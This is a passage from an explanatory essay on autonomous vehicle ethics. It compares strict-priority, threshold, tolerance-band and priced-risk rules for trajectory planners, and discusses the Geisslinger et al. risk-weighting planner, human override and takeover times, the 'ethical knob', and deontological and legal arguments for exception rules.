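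Huemer also extends the argument from prohibitions to every kind of strict priority, including rules that require people to promote something. For example, a rule might require a manufacturer to buy any safety upgrade that removes at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious injury per trip, whatever it costs. Suppose a better radar and better brakes each remove a 0.8-in-100,000 chance. The manufacturer could reject each upgrade as too expensive if it considered them separately, but it would have to buy them as a package because together they exceed the threshold.

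The obvious solution, counting everything the car does together, would stop large fleets from operating at all. Huemer illustrates the problem with criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted level, they will almost certainly convict somebody innocent over millions of trials. Similarly, if each pass carries a chance of just 1 in 100 million, a thousandth of the threshold above, a fleet that makes 100 million passes a year still has a 63% chance of seriously injuring at least one cyclist that year. That is far above the threshold, so those passes would be forbidden.

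### Counting the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by applying it to each possible victim. On their view, prohibitions of this kind can rest on what each person is entitled to object to. The two cyclists each face a risk of 0.8 in 100,000, so neither can object to a risk above the threshold. Nobody faces the combined risk of 1.6 in 100,000, so the car may pass both.

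This fits how people think about traffic. A cyclist has reason to care about her own risk and no special reason to care how many strangers the same fleet overtakes. But if the fleet's cars pass her 250 times a year with the same risk, her chance of a serious injury from them is about 0.2% a year, or 200 times the threshold. The designers would have to decide whether the threshold applies to one pass, a year or a lifetime.

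Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk can favour a policy that harms many people over one that might harm a single person. To adapt his example, suppose a company must choose between a manoeuvre that puts one cyclist at a 1.1 in 100,000 risk of injury and a software update that puts each of a million people at a 0.9 in 100,000 risk. The limit forbids the manoeuvre, with 0.000011 expected injuries, but may permit the update, with nine. This seems a decisive objection to using the limit alone, but it is much less serious if the company must also keep the total number of injuries low.

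### Limiting what property can count for

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected utility theory to give a different reply. They limit how important all the lesser things can be together, rather than making a life infinitely important. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example with headaches. One headache has a value of −1, two together −1.5, three −1.75 and so on. The total never reaches −2, so if a death has a value of −2, no number of headaches outweighs it. But every value is finite, so a small enough chance of a death can be better than a certain headache.

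For a car, the designers could decide that all property damage together never counts for more than a hundredth of a serious injury. One formula that does this is

value of damage = 0.01 · d / (d + 1,000,000)

where d is the damage in euros and a serious injury counts as 1. To avoid 30,000 euros of damage, the car would accept up to an extra 0.03% chance of injury. For 1 million euros it would accept 0.5%, and for 10 million about 0.9%. It would never accept 1%, even to save a factory. This gives designers a firm upper limit without making them treat tiny risks as seriously as large ones.

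Smith objects that this way of counting values people unequally, since the tenth person's headache matters less than the first person's. Similarly, the owner of the second damaged van would count for less than the owner of the first, though that seems easier to accept than with headaches, particularly if both owners have insurance. A more practical problem is when to restart the count. If the limit applied to everything a fleet damaged in a year, the first few months of scrapes would use up most of it, and the cars would then drive as though property hardly mattered. A limit on each manoeuvre would avoid this, but a single crash that damaged ten vans would then count for less than ten crashes that damaged one van each.

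### Which small risks may a planner ignore?

Another option is to keep strict priority but ignore risks too small to matter. In *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018), an official must decide whether to raise a speed limit, and pedestrian safety comes strictly before passenger satisfaction. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a safety loss of 1,000 units. If she keeps it, drivers and pedestrians may grow complacent, and there is a 45% chance of carelessness, with a loss of 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit if she raises the limit and 0.9 if she keeps it, so she should keep it.

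Critics of strict priority think such a small chance should not decide the matter. Lee-Stronach answers that the official may ignore chances below a threshold that can vary with context. The right threshold is the one that leads to the best results when she follows it as a general rule, given the stakes, the quality of her information and the time she has. If she ignored the 0.1% chance, she would raise the limit.

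But raising the limit has the larger expected safety loss. Ignoring the small chance makes the official overlook more than half the danger in the comparison, while leaving her just as fanatical about safety. Lee-Stronach argues for ignoring it because people don't have time to weigh every remote possibility. That makes sense for an official with a pile of reports. A planner also has little time, but once it has calculated a 0.1% chance, there is no benefit in discarding the result.

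Smith would decide which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. A child running out from behind a parked bus is a normal hazard, even if the chance on any given day is tiny, while a bridge would collapse under the car only if something quite abnormal happened. This matches how people often excuse accidents. However, current planners work with probabilities, so designers would need a way to rank situations by abnormality.

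A tolerance band ignores small differences in risk rather than small risks. With a band of 0.1 percentage points, the vehicle would treat two trajectories as equally safe if their chances of injury differed by less than that, and would choose the cheaper one. This causes problems when there are three options.

| Trajectory | Chance of injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00% | 60,000 euros |
| B | 0.08% | 30,000 euros |
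| C | 0.16% | none |

B ties with A on safety and is cheaper, so B beats A. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their difference in risk is 0.16 points, which is outside the band that counts as a tie. The planner's ranking would therefore be circular. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds the same weakness in a model that gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophes. He argues that such a model must either allow circular choices, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

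Designers can break the circle by measuring the band from the safest available trajectory. The planner would keep A and B, discard C and choose B. But the choice then depends on A, which the car does not take. If the planner had not generated A, B would be the safest trajectory, C would fall within the band, and the car would choose C. Planners generate only a limited sample of possible paths, so a gap in the sample could double the risk the car takes.

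### Putting a high price on injury

Huemer proposes giving up strict priority and using large but finite weights. If a certain injury to someone counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of injury counts against it with weight p × W. An infinite weight would not work, even for someone who believes in strict priority. Smith imagines three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. Multiplying any of these by infinity gives infinity, so all three drugs would count as equally bad.

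Governments choose a finite weight using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 132 dollars to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay 13.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2023 and regularly updates it for changes in prices and incomes. It values a serious injury, the third of six levels on a medical scale, at 10.5% of that, or about 1.4 million dollars.

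If we treat dollars and euros as equal, the strict rule's 3 billion euros per injury is about 2,000 times the official American value. But the car in the van example stops swerving towards the pedestrian only when an injury is valued at 3.3 million euros, and the official value is well below that. A designer who copied the official value would have the car expose a pedestrian to a 1% risk of serious injury to save a van.

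That result should make designers cautious about copying the figure. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their own small risks, and the department uses it mainly to decide whether regulations and road projects are worth their cost. But the pedestrian gets nothing for her risk, while the van's owner and insurer save 30,000 euros. One response is to value risks to people who do not benefit at several times the official figure. The planner could then still compare any two trajectories, and it would take even the smallest risks into account.

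The table compares strict priority with three alternatives. In each row, one trajectory causes the damage shown with no risk of injury, and the other causes no damage but carries the chance of injury shown. The threshold rule puts avoiding injury first when the chance of injury is above 0.01%, and otherwise uses a price of 3 million euros per injury. The tolerance band is 0.01 percentage points. The last column uses a price of 50 million euros per injury at every level of risk.

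| Damage | Chance of injury | Strict priority | Threshold | Tolerance band | High price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 0.001% | takes the damage | takes the damage | takes the risk | takes the damage |
| 30,000 euros | 0.001% | takes the damage | takes the risk | takes the risk | takes the risk |
| 30,000 euros | 0.05% | takes the damage | takes the damage | takes the damage | takes the risk |
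| 10 million euros | 1% | takes the damage | takes the damage | takes the damage | takes the risk |

The tolerance band does worst, since it endangers someone to avoid a 10-euro scratch. The high price and the threshold give the same answer for very small risks but different answers for larger ones. In the last row, following the threshold rule amounts to spending a billion euros per injury avoided, which a consequentialist would call a waste. Defenders of the rule would say that nobody should have to face a 1% chance of serious injury to save someone else's property. Their position is attractive for risks that fall on one identifiable person, but only a price gives sensible answers for the tiny risks that make up most driving, so a threshold rule needs a price too.

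### A planner with a cap on risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines weighing with a limit of this kind. For each trajectory, the planner calculates the risk to every road user, defined there as expected harm. The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users may go.

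Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury in American crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) · √( v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 · v(A) · v(B) · cos α )

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The model also includes the area of impact and whether a person is inside a vehicle. It excludes age and sex. It also excludes property damage, because Geisslinger and colleagues hold that personal injury must clearly come first.

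The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether their risk stays below a **maximum acceptable risk**. The planner can use a trajectory above this cap only if no better one exists. In one example, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap, so the car stays behind them, however long that takes.

If there are valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined score for risk, lost mobility and discomfort. If there are none, it considers only risk. The cap works as a threshold rule that puts health before time and comfort, but below it the planner can trade a little safety for a faster trip.

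The risk cost combines four principles:

J(risk) = w(B) · J(B) + w(E) · J(E) + w(M) · J(M) − w(B) · J(R)

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J(B) | Total risk (the Bayes principle) | Average risk across all road users |
| J(E) | Equality | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J(M) | Concern for the worst off (maximin) | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, ignoring its probability |
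| J(R) | Responsibility | Risk to people who helped to create the danger |

The equality term can change a decision. Suppose a close pass gives a cyclist a risk of 9 in 10,000 and gives the car's passenger and an oncoming driver a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. A wider pass gives all three a risk of 4 in 10,000. In those units, the average risk is 3.7 for the close pass and 4 for the wide one, so a planner that minimised total risk would pass closely. The average difference between pairs is 5.3 for the close pass and zero for the wide one. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 9 for the close pass and 4 for the wide one, so the car gives the cyclist more room.

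The maximin term is harder to balance, because it ignores probabilities and can easily outweigh the other terms. A possible harm of 0.3 is hundreds of times larger than a typical risk. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power, γ. If γ is 1, the term stays at 0.3 and controls the decision. If γ is 10, it shrinks to about 0.000006 and hardly matters. The choice of γ thus largely determines how much priority the planner gives the worst off, whatever the term's official weight.

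The responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts if that person caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small share of responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. The reduction is always less than 100%, so increasing a reckless person's risk should never make a plan score better. This holds only if the planner averages J(R) over all road users, as it does with J(B). The formula in the published preprint omits this step, so a developer who copied it literally could build a car that favors plans that endanger the person at fault.

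Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

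In the 100 riskiest cases for each group, both planners that considered risk exposed everybody to less of it than the standard planner did. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more. The total harm from crashes that happened in the simulation mostly followed the same pattern, but the ethical planner's advantage over the selfish one for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

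The experiment shows that a car can protect others much better with little added risk to its own occupants. It does not show that four principles are better than one, because the comparison did not include a planner that minimised only total risk. Such a planner might have achieved most of the improvement. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the model and gives it a better method for predicting movements. This should make the risk estimates more accurate, but it cannot determine how to weigh them.

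Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend any particular weights or a value for the cap. They want society to agree on these and leave open whether the values could differ between countries or even individual users. A cap on each trajectory does not limit the risk from the whole fleet. If the cap were 1 in 100,000 and each of 1,000 cars came close to it ten times a day, the fleet would seriously injure about 36 people a year without exceeding the cap. The operator would need a second limit, on injuries per million kilometres. Jackson and Smith's objection does not apply to this limit, because adding more trips does not raise the rate. However, a limit on the rate alone would allow a few very dangerous manoeuvres among many safe ones.

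## Should a human decision override the vehicle's?

With a planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, society or individual users set the vehicle's priorities before the trip by choosing the weights, and the vehicle applies them without further human input. Many people who call for human control instead want a driver or a remote operator to be able to overrule the vehicle at the moment of decision.

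In the van case, a live override would let the passenger grab the wheel as the van came into view. With an advance choice, she might have decided a month earlier how much weight the vehicle should give a pedestrian's injury compared with her own.

### The case for a live override

If a driver swerves and hits someone, a court can ask her what she saw and why she acted as she did. When software makes that decision, the people who shaped it may work for several companies, and perhaps none of them did anything clearly wrong. An override gives one person the power to prevent the harm, which is a reason to hold that person responsible for it.

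Self-determination is another argument for allowing a human override. People generally decide for themselves which bodily risks to take, and a passenger who cannot stop or redirect the car has lost some of that control. The German Ethics Commission raised a related concern when it warned against reducing people to elements in a network.

The most practical argument for a human override is that people notice things the software misses. A planner can allow for uncertainty about an object it has detected, but it cannot weigh the death of a pedestrian it has not recognised as one. The software failed in this way in the Tempe crash, where an attentive operator might have braked in time.

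### How quickly can people take over?

Even if Uber's software had sounded an alarm when it first detected Elaine Herzberg, the operator would have had only 5.6 seconds before impact to look up from her phone, understand the situation and brake.

In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people drove at 70 mph with the automation on and took back control when asked, without any emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres.

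*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compares average takeover times from 129 studies of cars that at least steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. It uses three methods, including comparisons within and between studies. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had earlier practice in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the alarm. Drivers who were holding a device or doing a visual task took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

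These averages probably make live override look safer than it is. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals took much longer than the average, and that collisions happen to the slowest drivers. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and the meta-analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

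Better alarms can save some time, but they would help a driver in few dilemmas. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² stops in about two seconds, so if the software can warn the driver three seconds before a collision, it can usually stop the car itself. Most of the remaining dilemmas are ones the software recognises too late to stop the car, which is also too late for a driver whose attention has to be called back to the road.

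A driver who is already watching does not need an alarm, but staying attentive becomes harder as the automation becomes more reliable and leaves her less to do. A live override therefore works worst in highly reliable cars, where it is rarely needed.

### When the machine overrides the driver

Automatic emergency braking gives the vehicle priority over the driver. If she does not react to an imminent collision, the system brakes without her consent. Hardly anyone thinks this violates her freedom, because a driver does not choose to hit a pedestrian she hasn't noticed.

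The UN regulation on emergency braking in cars requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking, for instance by pushing the accelerator right down. The car can therefore brake when the driver fails to act, but she can still override it deliberately. Similarly, pilots normally defer to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they can overrule it, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system.

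### What remote staff may decide

In a driverless taxi, any live human decision has to come from a passenger or remote staff. Under section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, a technical supervisor can approve a way round for a stuck car, but the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal-risk state. The supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the car at any time, but it must then come to a safe stop by itself.

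Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that its remote staff give guidance when a car requests it but do not drive the cars.

Human approval works well if few cars request it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for staff to confirm how to cross junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo said that the requests piled up and that cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Requiring human approval for every doubtful manoeuvre would cause such queues more often, unless operators employed enough staff to handle demand on the worst day of the year.

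### Control without a hand on the wheel

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that control does not require somebody ready to intervene. They developed their account of **meaningful human control** for the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings. The account sets two conditions.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts relevant to them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A car that slowed down for school signs,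 and not for children, would fail in the same way beside a playground without a sign.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

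The car in Tempe had a human operator with a brake pedal, but it still failed the first condition because it did not respond to the person crossing. Responsibility traces partly to the distracted operator and partly to the people at Uber who relied on her attention. A car with no driver could do better on both conditions if its makers understood its limits and the car reliably responded to the reasons people have for slowing down.

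Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control explains why control can begin at the design stage, but not what priorities a car should have. They say that a system under such control can still pursue bad goals, and their definition leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The passenger may want the car to protect her first, while the legislature wants it to protect everyone equally.

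### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores letting a passenger choose beforehand how the car should act in a dilemma. The passenger would have three modes to choose from. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths and settles ties by a default or at random. The passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when a child is on board.

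The proposal rests partly on the defence of necessity, which may protect a human driver who saves her own life by killing a pedestrian but probably wouldn't protect a programmer. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is again the one whose life is at stake, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence might apply, although she might still have to pay compensation and her insurer might charge more for the egoistic mode.

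The knob has no effect if the car can only choose between people outside it. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians might argue that she merely let them die, whereas swerving would have meant killing a passer-by. This distinction is no longer convincing when somebody chooses in advance, so the car would minimise deaths.

Because real outcomes are uncertain, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with continuous settings. If x is the weight of a passenger's life, the weight of another person's life is

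y = 1 − x

The car multiplies each person's chance of dying by the weight assigned to that person and chooses the option with the lower result. In the table, swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only a pedestrian.

| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
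| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | goes straight |

If there are several people on a side, the car multiplies that side's figure by the number of people. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the figures in the first row would become 1.2 and 0.72, and the car would go straight.

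The continuous knob is an aggregate objective in which the passenger sets one of the weights. Only its two ends give one person strict priority over the other, but at 0.95 the passenger still counts 19 times as much as the pedestrian. In the last row, the car kills the pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and say the manufacturer should also be liable if the knob permits an illegal setting.

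The EU's 2022 ban on putting occupants first would already rule out every knob setting above 0.5. Such a limit is reasonable because the knob makes the passenger responsible for the choice, but responsibility alone does not give her the right to put extra risk on a pedestrian without his consent.

### Why a common setting might suit everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller think even passengers would be worse off if they could choose their cars' settings. Surveys suggest that buyers prefer cars that protect them, and once some people choose selfish settings, others have reason to follow. Gogoll and Müller describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

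In an invented emergency, a car carrying one member of a family must either sacrifice him or kill two members of another family in a second car. Each family is equally likely to be in either position. An impartial car sacrifices its occupant, and a selfish one saves him. The table gives each family's expected deaths per emergency.

| | Family B chooses impartial | Family B chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
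| **Family A chooses impartial** | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | A: 1.5, B: 0 |
| **Family A chooses selfish** | A: 0, B: 1.5 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If family B chooses the impartial setting, family A can reduce its own expected deaths from 0.5 to zero by choosing the selfish one. If B chooses the selfish setting, A can reduce them from 1.5 to 1 by doing the same. B faces the same incentives, so both choose selfish settings, and each family has twice as many expected deaths as it would if both cars were impartial.

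*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarizes an example from Gogoll and Müller with three people in two cars, giving one expected death under a mandatory setting and 1.5 under selfish settings. These figures fit a case in which each car is equally likely to be the one that can choose. If the car with two people chooses, one person dies under either setting. If the car with one person chooses, one person dies under the mandatory setting and two die under the selfish one. On average, each person would then have a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory setting, instead of one in two under the selfish one.

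Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require all cars to minimise harm to everyone affected, through a standard that binds manufacturers directly. Their argument is strong if people care mainly about their own safety, but that may not always be true. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl found that people were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. Higher insurance premiums for selfish settings could also change the incentives without a mandate.

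The argument also depends on people changing places often enough. Someone who always drives alone would always be the person sacrificed in the two-family emergency, so the impartial setting would not be in his interest. There may still be good moral reasons to impose it on him, but they do not come from the prisoner's dilemma.

### Should the car have no ethics setting?

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both the personal and the mandatory setting. He wants cars to have no rules that let them choose one human life over another. His deontological argument starts with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver presumably consents, since he earns his wages that way. Nobody can presume that he also consents to being run over to keep a customer's car from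 crashing into a truck. A selfish setting uses people merely as a means to benefit the passenger.

A mandatory setting does the same for the benefit of a larger group, and Bracanović thinks it makes no difference that the state is responsible. A referendum wouldn't help either, because a majority can approve something wrong. The mandatory setting also takes a life-and-death moral decision away from the individual.

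Bracanović adds a utilitarian argument. If doctors could kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs, people would be afraid to enter a hospital. He expects similar fear if any road user might become the person a car sacrifices for others. But most people don't have to visit a hospital on a given day, whereas they already risk being hit by a car, and a mandatory setting would on average reduce that risk. Bracanović acknowledges this reply and says he is not trying to settle what people would actually feel.

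Bracanović admits that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. For the sake of argument, he supposes that cars without ethics settings prevent 80% of road deaths and that settings could prevent the remaining 20%. In a country with 3,000 road deaths a year, his position would then allow 600 deaths a year that settings could prevent. The real difference would surely be much smaller, because dilemmas are rare, but he holds that how lives are saved can matter more than the number saved.

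It is unclear how to build a car without an ethics setting. The planner has to choose a trajectory, and even a car that always braked in its lane would put some people at more risk than others. Designers could leave the number and identity of potential victims out of the score, so that the car at least would not steer at anyone to save others. That would meet Bracanović's objection, but it would still be an ethics setting in the ordinary sense, because people chose it for moral reasons and it affects who dies. In the German code's terms, it would be a ban on using information.

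### Where the human decision should take priority

A strict rule that human decisions override the car's would require it to obey a drunk passenger who told it to drive onto the pavement. German law avoids this by distinguishing commands to stop from commands to carry out a manoeuvre. The car must always obey a command to stop, though it decides how to do so safely. It must obey a command to carry out a manoeuvre only if it finds that the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. This seems right, because a mistaken swerve can kill someone, while a safe stop rarely harms others even if ordering it was a mistake.

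The car's check can also be wrong, and then a well-informed person should override it. A supervisor with several minutes and a clear view from the car's cameras may know that the obstacle ahead is an empty cardboard box. Designers could set a threshold rule under which the car waits for a human decision whenever it can safely wait for, say, 30 seconds. In an emergency that leaves two seconds, the car would follow its own planner unless a driver who was already watching deliberately intervened.

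Time and information are not enough to justify a human override that puts somebody else at risk. Bracanović imagines a committee that can freeze time during a crash and deliberate for as long as it likes. He argues that it would still wrong the people it sacrificed if it did not consult them. A passenger who sets the vehicle's priorities with a knob has a weaker claim to decide than this committee, because she also has a personal interest in the result.

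A passenger is entitled to accept more risk for herself. A knob that could be turned from equal weight on everyone's life towards altruism, but not towards self-interest, would let her do that if everyone else in the car agreed. Parents who set it for a child would be deciding about a life other than their own, so the law might require the equal setting whenever a child is on board.

Choices that affect other road users need a decision-maker who also represents them. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine, where respecting the patient's wishes conflicts with preventing harm. The people affected choose the rules in advance, and the robot only carries them out. To make the choice fair, these people imagine that they do not know which position they will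 be in. The rules can have exceptions, depending on how critical and urgent the medicine is.

How an autonomous car decides affects every pedestrian and cyclist, so an elected legislature has a better claim to set the rules than a passenger or a manufacturer. The legislature could specify how the car treats people outside it and let passengers choose only how much extra risk to accept for themselves.

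## What could justify an exception rule?

An aggregate objective always selects the trajectory with the best total outcome. An exception rule sometimes selects a trajectory with a worse total, so its supporters have to justify that choice. Some appeal to people's rights, and others to what everyone at risk would agree to. Some deny that small harms can add up to a large one. Consequentialists can argue that fixed rules have better results in the long run, and moral psychologists can argue that they match how people judge one another.

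### Rights that the law protects

Suppose a runaway lorry is about to hit five people at a bus stop. An autonomous car could push an occupied van into the lorry's path, which would save the five but kill the van's driver. A planner that only counted deaths would push the van.

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright gives a reason not to in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*. Her own example is the footbridge case, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a heavy man onto the track. She uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of right, which the state may enforce, and ethical duties, which nobody may force on anyone else. The duty not to kill the man is a duty of right, while the duty to help the five is ethical. Even if the man ought to sacrifice himself, nobody may make him, and the same goes for the driver of the van.

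Wright gives public law this authority because people reasonably disagree about their rights, and nobody is born with the authority to settle such disputes for everyone else. Only laws that everyone could consent to can settle these disputes while still treating people as equals. A manufacturer who believes in minimising deaths must therefore defer to the law, unless the law clearly violates people's equality.

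Under the resulting rule, a car may not violate an innocent person's legal rights to help others. The rule does not settle cases where legal duties conflict. If a car with failed brakes must hit either five people ahead or one person in the next lane, the manufacturer could be liable for battery if the car swerves and for a defective design if it doesn't. Wright argues that nobody can justly enforce contradictory duties, so the law must be revised until it is consistent. Until then, she would let designers minimise harm, provided they can also give a reasonable legal argument for their choice.

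One objection is that the line between law and ethics varies by country. In Germany and France, failing to help someone in danger can be a crime, so helping the five could be a legal duty too. Wright could reply that these laws do not allow anyone to kill a bystander to help others. That is true, but then the law already treats killing as worse than failing to help, and Kant's distinction does not explain why it should.

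### Reasons that everyone could act on

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim try to derive rules from what it means to act for a reason. They begin with a problem in an earlier system for health-care robots, which scored each option by how well it satisfied duties such as helping patients and respecting their autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by one point each if it had an innocent manager sent to prison. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit from its violation.

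They propose testing the reasons for an action instead. Someone who thinks certain reasons justify an action must accept that they justify it for anyone else in the same position. The action is therefore wrong if those reasons would no longer hold once everyone acted on them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, write this test in modal logic, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

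◇ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent *a*, and A(a) means that *a* takes the action. The arrow means that an agent treats the reasons as sufficient for acting, and ∀x extends this to every agent. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "*a* can rationally believe that". For an autonomous car, the agent is the designer.

Suppose an autonomous ambulance uses its siren whenever this would shorten its trip, even without an emergency. If every ambulance did so, other drivers would probably stop giving way, and the siren would no longer save time. The policy would then fail the test. Whether it actually fails depends on how drivers would respond, which is a question for research.

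A further principle forbids actions that the agent must believe will interfere with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent. Killing or seriously injuring people interferes with almost anything they might plan to do. Kim and colleagues give both moral tests strict priority over an aggregate objective, so the agent should choose the action with the highest expected benefit only from among those that pass both.

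They apply the autonomy principle to a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver does not brake, she is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. If she brakes, the car behind may hit hers. Braking passes the test because she can still believe the other driver will stop in time, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails the test, so she should brake.

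This gives certainty far too much importance. The principle would permit braking even if it had a 95% chance of killing three people in the car behind. And if the pedestrian had a 1% chance of jumping clear, the principle would also permit not braking, and the choice would depend on expected benefit. Since a planner can hardly ever predict outcomes with certainty, the principle would hardly ever apply. Designers could apply it above, say, a 90% chance of serious injury, but it would then be a threshold rule, and they would have to justify the threshold.

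### Who has to bear a danger?

Criminal lawyers have long asked when people may save themselves by harming someone else, and the legal scholar Ivó Coca-Vila applies their answers to cars. He starts from the principle that people must bear their own misfortunes. They may shift a danger onto somebody who helped to cause it, unless that would do much more harm than it prevents. They may shift it onto an uninvolved person only if they stand to lose far more than that person does, as when a hiker damages someone's hut to avoid freezing to death. In his view, even ten lives do not outweigh one.

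| Situation | What the car should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail, and only hitting a pedestrian on the pavement would save the passenger | Stay off the pavement | The pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger |
| Ten young adults run into the road, and swerving would kill an elderly cyclist | Hit the group | They helped to cause the danger, and their number does not count |
| Only an emergency escape lane would save the passenger, but two children are playing in it | Enter the lane | The lane exists for this purpose, so the danger falls on anyone in it |
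| Braking would kill a motorcyclist who is following too closely, and not braking would kill a careless pedestrian | Choose at random | Both are equally involved |
| Staying in lane would kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, and changing lanes would slightly injure one with a helmet | Change lanes | A life vastly outweighs a slight injury |

In the last case, if swerving would break a bone of the rider with the helmet, Coca-Vila would have the car stay in its lane and kill the rider without one, on the grounds that riding without a helmet reduces what a person can demand of others. This protects careful riders from being targeted for their caution, as Goodall feared they would be, but in this case it causes far more harm than it prevents.

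The case of the cyclist is even harder to accept, because ten people die for a moment's carelessness. Coca-Vila replies that the law protects separate individuals and does not treat society as one big person whose losses can be added up, so the cyclist's rights do not shrink when more people put him in danger. Coca-Vila adds that a drowning person does not lose the law's protection just because 1,000 other people want to avoid jellyfish stings. But that example shows only that many trivial harms cannot outweigh a life, not that ten lives cannot outweigh one.

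### Does it matter that a machine decides?

The philosopher Linda Eggert suspects that the principles that apply to people who cause harm sometimes differ from those that apply to machines. People are usually allowed to give their own lives some priority over the lives of strangers, but a state has to treat all its citizens' lives as equally valuable. If so, a car that the state has approved might not be allowed to favour its passenger as much as a human driver could.

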